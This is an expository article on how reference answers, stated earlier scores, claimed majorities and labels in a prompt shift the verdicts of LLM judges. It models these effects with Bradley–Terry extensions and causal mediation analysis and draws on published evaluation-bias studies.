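# How reference answers, stated scores and earlier conversation pull an LLM judge's preference

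## LLM judges and what counts as an anchor

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score a response or to choose between responses. Developers use LLM judges in place of human raters to compare chatbots, filter content and decide whether a draft needs another revision. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name and made the early case for it, reporting that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. But a judge's prompt often contains more than a question and the answers to it. It may also include a reference answer, a score from an earlier round, or a remark about what other people thought.

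*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one such remark changed the judge's choice. A user asked for a description of the taste of freshly baked bread. Assistant A said it couldn't taste, then described the bread's warmth, slight sweetness and crunchy crust in one sentence. Assistant B wrote a longer paragraph that mentioned butter, aroma and texture. GPT-4-Turbo chose A. When Ye and colleagues showed the model the same two answers with an added line claiming that 70% of people believe B's answer is better, it chose B.

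In its first explanation, GPT-4-Turbo credited A with the aroma and the butter, which are in B, and faulted B for the disclaimer, which is in A. Both explanations therefore praise the longer answer, and the first verdict may have been a mix-up of letters that the added line happened to correct. Ye and colleagues rate A as the better answer and count the change as bias. Their aggregate figures are better evidence than this example. Over 150 pairs, GPT-4-Turbo kept its original verdict 63.8% of the time when the prompt included a line like this one, with claimed majorities from 60% to 90%. It kept its verdict 85.6% of the time when they repeated the unchanged prompt on the dataset that supplied those pairs.

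### What a judge prompt contains

Ye and colleagues write the prompt as P = (I, Q, R), where I is an instruction, Q is a question and R is the response under review. For a comparison, two responses, R₁ and R₂, replace R. The instruction states the task and usually includes a rubric, the criteria the judge should apply. Ye and colleagues' comparison template lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, includes an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers, and specifies the format of the final line. Some prompts also include a reference answer, a model solution the judge can compare with the responses.

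In pointwise judgment, the judge scores one response at a time. In a typical template from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge writes out its reasoning, then gives a rating from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise judgment, the judge sees two responses and says which is better. Reference-guided judging adds a reference answer to either format, and the *Guide* recommends it for factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

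Zheng and colleagues note that pairwise judging becomes hard to scale because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, while pointwise scores can miss small differences and shift when the judge model changes. Ye and colleagues add that without a reference, context can easily sway a pointwise score. They expect comparison to reduce this problem, which is a reason to choose it, but their experiments did not test this, and the 63.8% above comes from pairwise judgments.

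A reference answer can also set the scale. In the scoring template that Ye and colleagues use, the reference is worth 8 out of 10, and only a response that significantly exceeds it can earn a 9 or a 10. *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025) uses a prompt that places the reference at the fourth of five tiers and includes a warning that other good answers may exist. The reference therefore serves as both a standard of correctness and a marker of where a good answer falls on the scale, and it could distort a judgment in either role.

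A judge's verdict is the score or choice it outputs, and its assessment is its estimate of how good each response is. The two can differ. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes judges with tool access that checked a database migration for themselves. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had migrated whether or not the prompt included a false pre-screening note, but it scored the run 0.99 without the note and 0.70, a fail, with it. This is one pointwise item, and the judge's view of the run's overall quality may have changed even though its finding about the rows did not.

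An anchor is material in the judge's prompt, other than the question, the responses under review and the criteria, that shifts the judgment. The line about 70% of people is an anchor. A fake citation added to one of the responses, which Ye and colleagues also tested, is not an anchor because it changes the response itself. The order and length of the responses are not anchors either.

Benchmark designers also use "anchor" to mean a fixed opponent. Rankings such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare each model with one such opponent to avoid comparing every pair of models. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) show that comparing all pairs of 22 models on 750 prompts takes 173,250 judgments, while using a single opponent takes about 16,500. They also find that middling models make better opponents than the strongest or weakest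 ones. Because the opponent's answer is one of the two being judged, the choice of opponent is a matter of tournament design and has no bearing on how extra text affects a judge.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual statistical model of pairwise choice leaves anchors out altogether. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Zermelo, which Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. Each response has one fixed score s, and the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the scores:

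P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Equal scores give a preference probability of 0.5, a lead of one unit gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so anything that raised both scores equally would not show up in the judge's choices.

The formula depends only on the question and the responses, so two prompts that share these must yield the same probability, whatever else they contain. A single changed verdict does not contradict this, since two runs of a judge that prefers A 92% of the time will disagree about 15% of the time. But if the formula holds, verdicts given with the extra line should agree with the earlier verdicts about as often as plain repeats do. Agreement was 63.8% with the extra line and 85.6% on plain repeats for GPT-4-Turbo, 61.0% and 91.5% for Claude-3.5, and 79.1% and 92.5% for GPT-4o.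 The samples differ somewhat (150 pairs with the line, and the full set of 439 for the repeats), but sampling is unlikely to explain gaps that large.

A statistical model of a judge's preferences can include terms for its biases. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends extra terms for the position of an answer and for a judge's affinity with particular models. Fang and colleagues give a general version that adds measured features of the comparison alongside the scores, much as a sports model adds a bonus for playing at home. An anchor could be added in the same way, but someone would have to know that it is in the prompt and estimate the size of its effect. A plain Bradley–Terry fit, which has no such term, will fold that effect into the scores of the responses. It is also not obvious that a separate term is the right correction, since an anchor might change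 the scores themselves, and it is rarely possible to tell from the verdicts alone whether it did.

The standard remedy for position bias does not carry over either. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that a judge's probability of preferring A to B and its probability of preferring B to A may not add up to 1, because the order of presentation matters, so it makes the two symmetric before fitting the model. This works because swapping the answers reverses the advantage, but a reference answer that resembles A would favour A in both orders.

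Verdicts of this kind also become training labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses LLM judges to label preference pairs for reward models, which score responses while another model trains. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses one "gold-standard" judge to annotate training data for other judges. Reward models commonly learn from pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula, with a learned reward in place of s, so if an anchor changed a label, the reward model would learn the anchor's effect as a property of the response.

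### Anchoring in people, and anchors that deserve some weight

The term "anchor" comes from psychology. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) showed participants a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65, then asked them to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The estimates differed by a little over a third as much as the numbers on the wheel, which carried no information about the United Nations. They proposed that people start from the number in front of them and adjust too little. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) cites replications in courtroom sentencing, negotiation and property valuation, and notes that the effect persists when people are experts, know about it or have an incentive to be accurate.

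Kapetanovic and colleagues ran a close equivalent of the wheel-of-fortune experiment on LLM judges by putting a random earlier score in the prompt. The score was unrelated to the quality of the answer, so any shift it caused in the judgment was error.

A correct reference answer is a different sort of anchor because it can improve the judge's verdicts. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, and counted a failure whenever it called an incorrect answer correct. With the default prompt it failed 14 times out of 20. Asking it to reason step by step reduced that to 6, and supplying a reference solution reduced it to 3. They also found an elementary problem that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately but misjudged after reading the wrong answers it was grading. The failure counts come from only 20 judgments per prompt by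 a 2023 model.

Influence is therefore a fault only where the anchor carries no information or gets more weight than it deserves. For scores, elementary statistics gives the right weight. Suppose the judge's own reading of a response has error variance a² and an independent earlier score has error variance b², both unbiased. The most accurate weighted average gives the earlier score a weight of a² / (a² + b²). If the two are equally reliable, the judge should move halfway to the earlier score. If the earlier score is a random draw, it should get no weight, while a correct solution to a problem the judge cannot solve should get nearly all the weight. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that human raters sometimes benefit from seeing an earlier score, because it can steady ratings that are individually noisy.

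Nobody knows b for a realistic anchor. Random scores and invented majorities avoid this problem because the right amount of influence is zero, but we learn little from them about how a judge treats an earlier score of middling quality. Kapetanovic and colleagues presented their random numbers as genuine prior evaluations, and they caution that their results do not show models knowingly following random values. Given what it has been told, a judge that defers a little to a plausible earlier score is not obviously making a mistake.

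One result from Ye and colleagues is evidence against the charitable reading, at least for invented majorities. A judge that treated the claimed majority as evidence should change its verdict more often for a 90% majority than for a 60% one. GPT-4-Turbo kept its verdict in 63.5% of cases at 60% and 62.3% at 90%, a difference too small to be meaningful with 150 pairs. Claude-3.5, if anything, kept its verdict more often against the larger majority (62.7% at 90%, 56.3% at 60%). The presence of the claim seems to have mattered more than the size of the majority.

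### Measuring the pull

The flip rate is the share of judgments that change when an experimenter adds or alters the anchor. In a study by Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1 labeled 167 marketing messages correctly without an anchor. With one, it changed 17 of those labels (10.2%) to the wrong label that the anchor named. Ye and colleagues report the complement, the robustness rate, so GPT-4-Turbo's 63.8% is a flip rate of 36.2%. A flip rate needs a baseline because some judgments change even when the same prompt is run again. Such changes probably account for about 14.4 of the 36.2 points, since the judge ran at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the output.

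The simplest measure for pointwise scores is the mean score shift, which is the average score with the anchor minus the average without it. On a scale from 0 to 5, Claude-4.5-Sonnet's scores fell by 0.706 on average when the prompt presented an answer as a revision with a low earlier score.

Cohen's d divides a shift like that by the typical spread of the scores:

d = (mean with anchor − mean without) / √((variance with + variance without) / 2)

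For Claude-4.5-Sonnet, d was −0.44. GPT-4.1's scores moved by fewer points (−0.411), but its d was larger in magnitude (−0.67) because its scores varied less to begin with. Which judge is more susceptible therefore depends on the measure. The shift in points matters for someone with a fixed pass mark, while d is more useful for comparing experiments that used different scales.

Flip rates in pairwise comparisons also depend on how close the two answers are. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a pull worth one unit of score raises a 50% preference to 73% but a 95% preference only to 98%, so the same anchor will flip many close pairs and hardly any lopsided ones. Ye and colleagues saw larger effects on pairs drawn from preference datasets than on factual questions, and they suggest that the preference pairs were more affected because their quality gaps were smaller. They tested different biases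 on the two sets, which could also explain the difference. Their explanation does fit the repeat rates, though. With nothing added to the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same judgment on repeat runs 99.0% of the time for the factual pairs and 85.6% of the time for the preference pairs.

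## Two routes from an anchor to a preference

The Bradley–Terry formula has no room for an anchor. A small extension gives an anchor two places to act:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(v_A(c) − v_B(c)) + γ(c))

Here c is the anchor, σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and v_A(c) and v_B(c) are the judge's assessments of the two responses when the prompt contains c. The sensitivity β sets how strongly a difference between the assessments affects the choice. The term γ(c) is the anchor's effect on the verdict that doesn't change either assessment. It favors A when positive and B when negative. An anchor takes the assessment route when it changes v_A or v_B, and the direct route when it changes γ.

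The model is an illustration with invented numbers, but its parts resemble those of models that researchers have fitted to real judges. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each judge its own sensitivity and adds terms for the position, length and model family of the responses. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) attaches a bias term to each response and adds a constant push towards whichever response comes first. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) adds a shift for each version of the prompt. In all three models, the underlying quality of a response does not depend on the rest of the prompt, so an anchor could enter them only as a push.

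### Three anchors acting on one pair

Suppose a judge uses a scale from 0 to 5, assesses A at 4.2 and B at 3.6, and has a sensitivity of 2. With no anchor, the log-odds of preferring A are 2 × (4.2 − 3.6) = 1.2, so the judge prefers A with probability σ(1.2) ≈ 0.77. Most of the arithmetic is easier in log-odds.

If the judge also sees a score of 2.0 that belongs to neither response, and both assessments move 30% of the way towards it, A falls to 3.54 and B to 3.12. The gap shrinks from 0.60 to 0.42 and the probability falls to 0.70. A shared pull like this cannot reverse the preference, because two numbers that move the same fraction of the way towards a third keep their order. The value of the shown score doesn't affect the size of the gap either. A score of 5.0 with the same 30% pull gives 4.44 and 4.02, which are also 0.42 apart. But if the 2.0 were attached to A alone, A would fall to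 3.54 while B stayed at 3.6, and the probability would fall to 0.47, which reverses the preference.

A reference answer can raise the assessments of the two responses by different amounts. If each assessment rises by the response's similarity to the reference, 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B, the assessments become 4.4 and 4.5, the gap is −0.1, and the probability of preferring A is 0.45. Only the difference of 0.7 between the gains affects the choice, and the preference reverses because 0.7 is larger than the original gap of 0.6.

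Finally, if the prompt states a verdict for B with a push of γ = −1.5, the log-odds are 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3 and the probability of preferring A is 0.43. The assessments are still 4.2 and 3.6, so the judge leans towards B even though it rates B lower.

| Anchor | v_A | v_B | Gap | γ | P(A preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 3.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Shown score of 2.0, 30% pull | 3.54 | 3.12 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.70 |
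| Reference closer to B | 4.40 | 4.50 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Stated verdict for B | 4.20 | 3.60 | 0.60 | −1.5 | 0.43 |

The reference and the stated verdict have nearly the same effect. Telling 0.45 from 0.43 would take roughly 3,000 repeats of each prompt, and the difference would still not reveal the route. The similarity gains add 2 × (0.2 − 0.9) = −1.4 to the log-odds, so a push of −1.4 with the assessments left at 4.2 and 3.6 gives the same 0.45. Any change in the assessments of a pair can be rewritten as a push in this way. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) attributes GPT-4's choice of a redundant answer to the answer's length, which raised the quality GPT-4 perceived in it. This assessment-route explanation may well be right, but a direct push towards longer answers would have produced the same choice.

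A steady proportional pull is also an assumption, and there is a little evidence on it from judges that score one answer at a time. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score one summary with earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 in the prompt. Its scores rose by 0.267 for each extra point in the earlier score. A proportional pull of that strength would lower the scores by about 0.47 on average from the unanchored mean of 4.245, and they actually fell by 0.43. When the prompt also warned the judge to disregard earlier scores, the slope dropped to −0.007, which implies almost no fall, but the scores still fell by 0.46. In that prompt, the presence of the metadata containing the earlier score seems to have lowered the new score, whatever the earlier score was.

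### Bradley–Terry violations and ties

All three anchors change the probability for the same two responses, so the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response one fixed score, cannot fit anchored and unanchored verdicts pooled together. When every prompt carries an anchor, a pull towards a shown score shrinks every gap between responses to 70% of its size, so each response still has one fixed score and the ranking stays the same. In the same setting, a reference gives each response a fixed score equal to its quality plus its similarity to the reference, which may change the ranking. The model fits both sets of verdicts perfectly, so a good fit does not rule out an anchor.

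A stated verdict can break the model even there. Bradley–Terry requires the log-odds for A over C to equal those for A over B plus those for B over C. Suppose we add a response C with an assessment of 3.0, and each prompt states a verdict for the weaker response of the pair. The log-odds are −0.3 for A over B and −0.3 for B over C, so those for A over C should be −0.6, a probability of 0.35. But the assessment gap between A and C is 2.4 and the verdict subtracts 1.5, so the actual log-odds are 0.9, a probability of 0.71. B tends to beat A, C tends to beat B, and A tends to beat C, which no set of fixed scores can reproduce. Such a cycle suggests a push attached to the comparison but doesn't prove it, because a judge whose assessment of a response depends on its opponent could also produce cycles.

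Xu and colleagues prove a related limit. If each response has its own quality and its own bias feature, such as elaborate wording, pairwise verdicts cannot separate the effect of quality from the effect of bias. Adding a multiple of the feature to every response's quality and subtracting the same multiple from the bias coefficient leaves the verdict probabilities unchanged. In 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, every value of the coefficient fit equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help. Verdicts can identify a constant push towards one position, though, because the order varies while the pair stays the same.

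Similarity to a reference is a feature of the response in this sense. If every verdict is collected with the reference in the prompt, we cannot tell how much of B's 4.5 comes from its quality and how much from its similarity to the reference. For verbosity, Xu and colleagues solve this problem by writing the same content at two levels of elaboration. The problem is easier to solve for an anchor, because the experimenter can have the judge compare the same two responses with the reference, without it, or with a different one. This design measures the size of the reference's effect but does not identify the route by which it changes the preference.

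Many judges score both responses, often in whole numbers, and pick the one with the higher score. Without rounding, shifting both scores by the same amount would not change the choice, but with rounding it can. If response A's score is 4.2 and B's is 3.6, both round to 4 and tie. Lowering both by 0.5 gives rounded scores of 4 and 3, so A wins, while lowering both by 0.9 gives a tie at 3. If pairs with a gap of 0.6 are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, 40% of them tie, and a shared shift makes as many ties as it breaks. Pulling both scores toward an anchor makes ties more common because it narrows the gap. When the gap narrows from 0.6 to 0.42, 58% of the same pairs tie.

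Shifting two scores by the same amount can also create a tie at the end of the scale. On a scale with a maximum of 5, for example, raising 4.2 and 3.6 by 1.5 puts both at 5. Judges that use little of the scale will run into this sooner. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges and found that two, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores in every dimension. When such a judge must choose between tied responses, the anchor's direct effect on its preference could break the tie.

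### Tests that tell the routes apart

If A and B are the same text, an anchor that applies to the whole prompt should change both assessments equally, and the probability of preferring A reduces to σ(γ). This probability is 0.5 with the shown score or the reference, and 0.18 with the stated verdict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses identical pairs to measure position bias. Because a tie is the correct verdict, it scores a judge by the probability of preferring a target response minus the probability of preferring the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. The same measure works for an anchor if the target is the response favored in the anchor, and it would be 0.64 for the stated verdict above.

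Position bias also shows up on identical pairs, so the experimenter needs both orders and a run without the anchor. An anchor attached to one copy, such as a label or an earlier score, might raise the judge's assessment of that copy, so a preference would not prove that the direct route is at work. The verdict format also affects how often judges call a tie. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters unlabeled pairs of summaries with equivalent content. The judges almost never called a tie when the prompt asked for a direct verdict, but did so on roughly 71% to 84% of the pairs when it told them to go through set criteria before deciding. For judges that always pick a side, the useful measure is how often they choose each copy.

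With many pairs, one can plot the log-odds of the verdict against the quality gap between the responses, measured without the anchor. In the example, the unanchored judge gives a line through the origin with slope 2. The shown score lowers the slope to 1.4 and leaves the intercept at 0. The stated verdict leaves the slope at 2 and moves the intercept to −1.5. The reference answer moves each pair up or down by a different amount, depending on which response is closer to the reference.

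*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020), a study of people reading charts, derives two quantities from a logistic fit of this kind. The first is the gap at which the judge is indifferent, which is minus the intercept divided by the slope. For the stated verdict it is 0.75, so A has to be 0.75 points better than B before the judge is equally likely to pick either. The second is the smallest gap at which the judge picks the better response 75% of the time, which is 1.1 divided by the slope. It grows from 0.55 to 0.78 under the shown score.

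This test goes wrong if the analyst ignores which response the anchor favoured. Liu and colleagues studied the equivalent mistake with position bias and showed that, for closely matched pairs, leaving position out of the model multiplies the fitted sensitivity by about 1 − D², where D is the judge's net preference for the first of two equally good responses. Averaging over both orders removes the preference for a side but not the reduction in sensitivity. One judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, chose the first response more than 99% of the time and ranked 17th of 18 judges for sensitivity in a fit that omitted position. For 15 judges, the predicted and observed reductions on held-out prompts had a correlation of 0.99.

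Suppose a stated verdict, rather than position, favours A in half the prompts and B in the other half, with a push of 1.5 each time. D is 0.64, the factor is 0.60, and an analyst who pools the prompts will find a slope of about 1.2 and an intercept of zero. This looks like a pull towards a shown score, although none of the judge's assessments have changed. The opposite error is also possible. The model in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* gives each prompt condition its own shift but keeps one slope per judge, so it cannot represent an anchor that compresses the gaps.

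A lower slope could also mean that the judge's assessments are intact but it gives them less weight, which would appear as a smaller β in the formula. The quality gap must also be measured independently of the anchored verdicts. Xu and colleagues built answers from a bank of true and false statements and defined quality as the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones. Human ratings or scores from separate prompts without the anchor would also work.

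Swapping which response the stated verdict favours separates the judge's own preference from the verdict's push. If the log-odds of choosing A are −0.3 when the verdict names B and 2.7 when it names A, half the sum, 1.2, is the judge's own preference, and half the difference, 1.5, is the push. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to separate preference for a response from preference for a slot. It codes five possible verdicts from −2 to +2 and cautions that treating them as evenly spaced can distort the result near the ends.

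Swapping the labels removes effects that come from adding any text at all. *Faithful or Fabricated?* labelled one summary in each pair as written by an LLM and the other as produced by a traditional method, then swapped the labels. Each time, it measured the share of the change in verdicts that went in the direction of the label. For judges that gave a direct verdict, the share was 1.00 with the true labels and about 0 with the swapped ones. Tapwal and colleagues conclude that these judges are highly sensitive to labels, but a preference that followed the label would score high both times. The result fits better with labels that push judges towards one fixed answer whichever way round they are, or with changes too small to matter, which the measure can't rule out because it is a ratio and ignores size.

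However, swapping does not separate the routes. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled one response as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swapped the labels, and found that judges consistently favoured whichever response had the newer date. The date may have improved the judges' opinion of the text, or it may have changed their choice without changing that opinion. A reference that resembles A in one prompt and B in the next leaves the same ambiguity.

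The most direct test asks the judge to score both responses in writing before it sees the anchor, then adds the anchor and asks for a verdict. If the judge gave A 4.2 and B 3.6 and then chooses B, its verdict contradicts its scores. The judge may have reassessed the responses when it read the anchor, so it helps to ask for the scores again afterwards. If the scores haven't changed, the contradiction points to the direct route.

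In a variant by Tapwal and colleagues, judges gave a verdict with exchanged labels, then learned the true labels and answered again. Between 76% and 85% of the answers changed when the judge had given the first verdict directly or after a prompt with set criteria. Only 5% to 22% changed when the judge had first written notes on each summary, with quotations, and had to score from those notes alone. The summaries in each pair had equivalent content, so the judges had little basis for keeping a verdict, and the rates would probably be lower for pairs with a real difference in quality. The judges also saw labels when they gave their first verdicts, so the variant does not show how labels would change a verdict first given without them.

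### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis is the general method for splitting an effect by route. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) traces it to Robins and Greenland in 1992, and many studies of language models use Pearl's 2001 definitions. For a judge, the anchor is the treatment, the verdict is the outcome, and the two assessments are mediators, meaning variables through which part of the effect passes.

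The total effect is the change in the verdict when the anchor appears and everything else follows from that. The natural direct effect is the change when the anchor appears but the assessments keep the values they would have had without it. The natural indirect effect is the change when the anchor stays out of the prompt but the assessments take the values they would have had with it. Suppose one anchor combines the reference and the stated verdict from the worked example. The probability of preferring A is then:

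| | Anchor absent at the verdict | Anchor present at the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments formed without the anchor | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Assessments formed with the anchor | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The total effect is a fall of 61 percentage points, from 0.77 to 0.15, calculated before rounding. The direct effect is a fall of 34 points and the indirect effect a fall of 32, which add up to 66. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes the total as the sum of the two, but here that holds only if the indirect effect is measured with the anchor still present, which gives a fall of 27 points, from 0.43 to 0.15. On the log-odds scale, the direct effect of −1.5 and the indirect effect of −1.4 do add up to the total of −2.9. A study that reports the percentage of an effect that goes through each route therefore has to say which scale it used.

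*A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) explains how to split the indirect effect further when there is more than one mediator. Here the higher assessment of A contributes +0.4 to the log-odds and the higher assessment of B contributes −1.8. An anchor's direct and indirect effects can also oppose each other, so a small total effect can hide two large ones. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) measured the direct and indirect effects of hints on question answering, with the model's written reasoning as the mediator. A metadata hint worked mostly by the direct route, while a hint made of black squares generally worked more through the reasoning. For Qwen-3-32B the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the written reasoning worked against the hint.

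Estimating the total effect requires few assumptions beyond random assignment of the anchor, but it does require a well-matched control. Kapetanovic and colleagues warn that their anchored prompt added an attempt number as well as a score, so comparing it with their revision-only prompt does not isolate the effect of the score. They suggest a matched prompt with an irrelevant number. The total effect, like a flip rate, also needs a baseline for chance changes, so *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) counts only changed verdicts beyond those expected by chance. Over twelve bias tests, most of them not about anchors in the sense used here, the median LLM judge from 2026 changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, and GPT-4o changed 8.7.

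Splitting the total takes stronger assumptions. One is that nothing else influences both the assessments and the verdict. When something does, the problem is called mediator–outcome confounding, and *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a benchmark of causal reasoning, lists it among the pitfalls that language models overlook. Randomising the anchor does not prevent it, because the assessments are still not randomised. Suppose length raises a response's score and also directly makes the judge more likely to choose it. A regression of verdicts on scores might then give a sensitivity of 2.5 instead of the true 2. The reference's change of −0.7 in the gap would appear to contribute −1.75 to the log-odds instead of the true −1.4, and the regression would show a direct effect of +0.35 that does not exist.

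Another assumption is overlap, or positivity, which requires the data to contain similar assessment gaps with and without the anchor. The nearest precedent for this problem in pairwise judging is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which holds length fixed. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the method fits a logistic regression of the judge's preference on the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then predicts the preference with the length difference set to zero. The adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. But *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the prediction is unreliable for a model that never wrote both long and short responses, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this. Similarly, if a reference always raises the assessment of the response closest to it by a wide margin, there may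 be no unanchored pairs with comparable gaps.

Copying text between prompts avoids both problems to some extent, because the experimenter sets the mediator instead of observing it. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) estimates the direct effect by changing the problem while keeping the reasoning chain fixed. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) takes reasoning that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote in the presence of a misleading cue, cuts it off at various points, pastes each fragment into the same question without the cue, and samples 30 answers from each. Any remaining shift towards the misleading answer must have come through the pasted text. For a judge, the same design would paste scores written with the anchor into a prompt without it, and scores written without the anchor into a prompt with it, which would fill in all four cells of the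 table above.

Pasted scores are also anchors, though. A judge may rely more on a written 4.2 than on its own unwritten impression, which would make the assessments look more influential than they are. Comparing verdicts from an unanchored prompt with and without pasted unanchored scores measures this effect.

The larger difficulty is that a written score is only a proxy for the judge's assessment. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) models the score using the quality of the text, the severity of the rater, the severity of the dimension, and the thresholds between adjacent scores. An anchor that shifted only the thresholds would change the written scores without changing the judge's assessment of the response. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) finds that replacing the judge model can independently change the zero point of its scores, the criteria they track, and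 their resolution. If anchors act in similar ways, a change of zero point does not affect a comparison, but a loss of resolution can be mistaken for a pull, and a change of criteria can be mistaken for a reference effect.

Rounding alone can lead an analyst to attribute an effect to the wrong route. On a half-point scale, the judge in the worked example writes 4.0 and 3.5 without the reference and 4.5 and 4.5 with it. The written gap changes by −0.5, but the real gap changes by −0.7. With a sensitivity of 2, the written scores account for −1.0 of the −1.4 change in log-odds, and the analyst will attribute the remaining −0.4 to a direct route that had no effect. Averaging scores over repeated runs, or weighting each possible score by the probability the judge gives it, would reduce this error but would not remove a shift in the thresholds.

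No published study seems to have run this decomposition on a pairwise judge, with an anchor as the treatment and the assessments of the two responses as the mediators. The closest, *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), edited the internal activations of 41 open-weight judges and found that 82% of the biased effect was indirect. The biases were position and length, and the mediators were components of the network. An effect that passes through those components could still have reached the verdict by either route described here.

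## How a reference answer shifts the comparison of two responses

Zheng and colleagues introduced reference-guided grading with MT-Bench, which still supplies references for its maths and reasoning questions by default. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) adapted MT-Bench's prompts to judge correctness alone. Its pairwise prompt states that the reference answer is always correct and tells the judge to first compare both answers with the reference, identify any mistakes, explain its reasoning and then output A or B.

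One MT-Bench question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. Suppose response A gives 3 and response B gives 0. A judge with a correct reference finds that only A matches it, treats B's different answer as a mistake and picks A. The judge only has to recognise when two texts reach the same result, so it can do this without working out the geometry. In the model from the previous section, the match widens the gap between the assessments of A and B in A's favour.

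MT-Bench's original reference for this question contains a sign error and gives an area of 0, so a judge following the same steps would choose B. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 of the GPT-4-written references for the maths and reasoning questions and found that 15 gave a wrong answer or reached the right one by invalid reasoning.

### Correct, wrong and irrelevant references

To test references more widely, Krumdick and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, and added the 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected references. Six models answered every question, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict, then built 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer from different models.

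Five of the six models then judged which answer in each pair was more correct. They saw every pair in both orders, and a choice that changed with the order counted as a tie. The judge was given no reference, an answer it had written itself, or the human-written reference. Cohen's κ measures the judge's agreement with the annotators, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With two options and no ties, a κ of 0.30 means the judge picks the correct answer about 65% of the time.

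The table splits the results by whether the judge model had answered the question correctly when it was a candidate.

| Judge | Judge's answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
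| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they could not answer, with an average κ of 0.19, compared with 0.64 on questions they could. A human reference raised these averages to 0.74 and 0.86, respectively. With a human reference, the weaker judge Qwen 2.5 7B did slightly better over all the pairs than GPT-4o did without one.

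Questions that a judge gets wrong are probably harder in other ways, and the wrong answers to them may contain subtler mistakes. But the human reference nearly closed the gap for Llama 3.3 70B (0.93 and 0.92), which suggests that the judge did worse on those questions mainly because it lacked the correct answer.

Three more kinds of reference help to show which property matters: human references edited to give a wrong final answer in the same style, references taken at random from other questions, and GPT-4o answers that the experts had judged correct. The researchers compared these on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, across all five judges. Agreement was 0.69 with the original human references, 0.61 with the verified GPT-4o answers, 0.50 with random references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the edited references. The researchers don't say whether these figures come from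 pairs, single answers or both.

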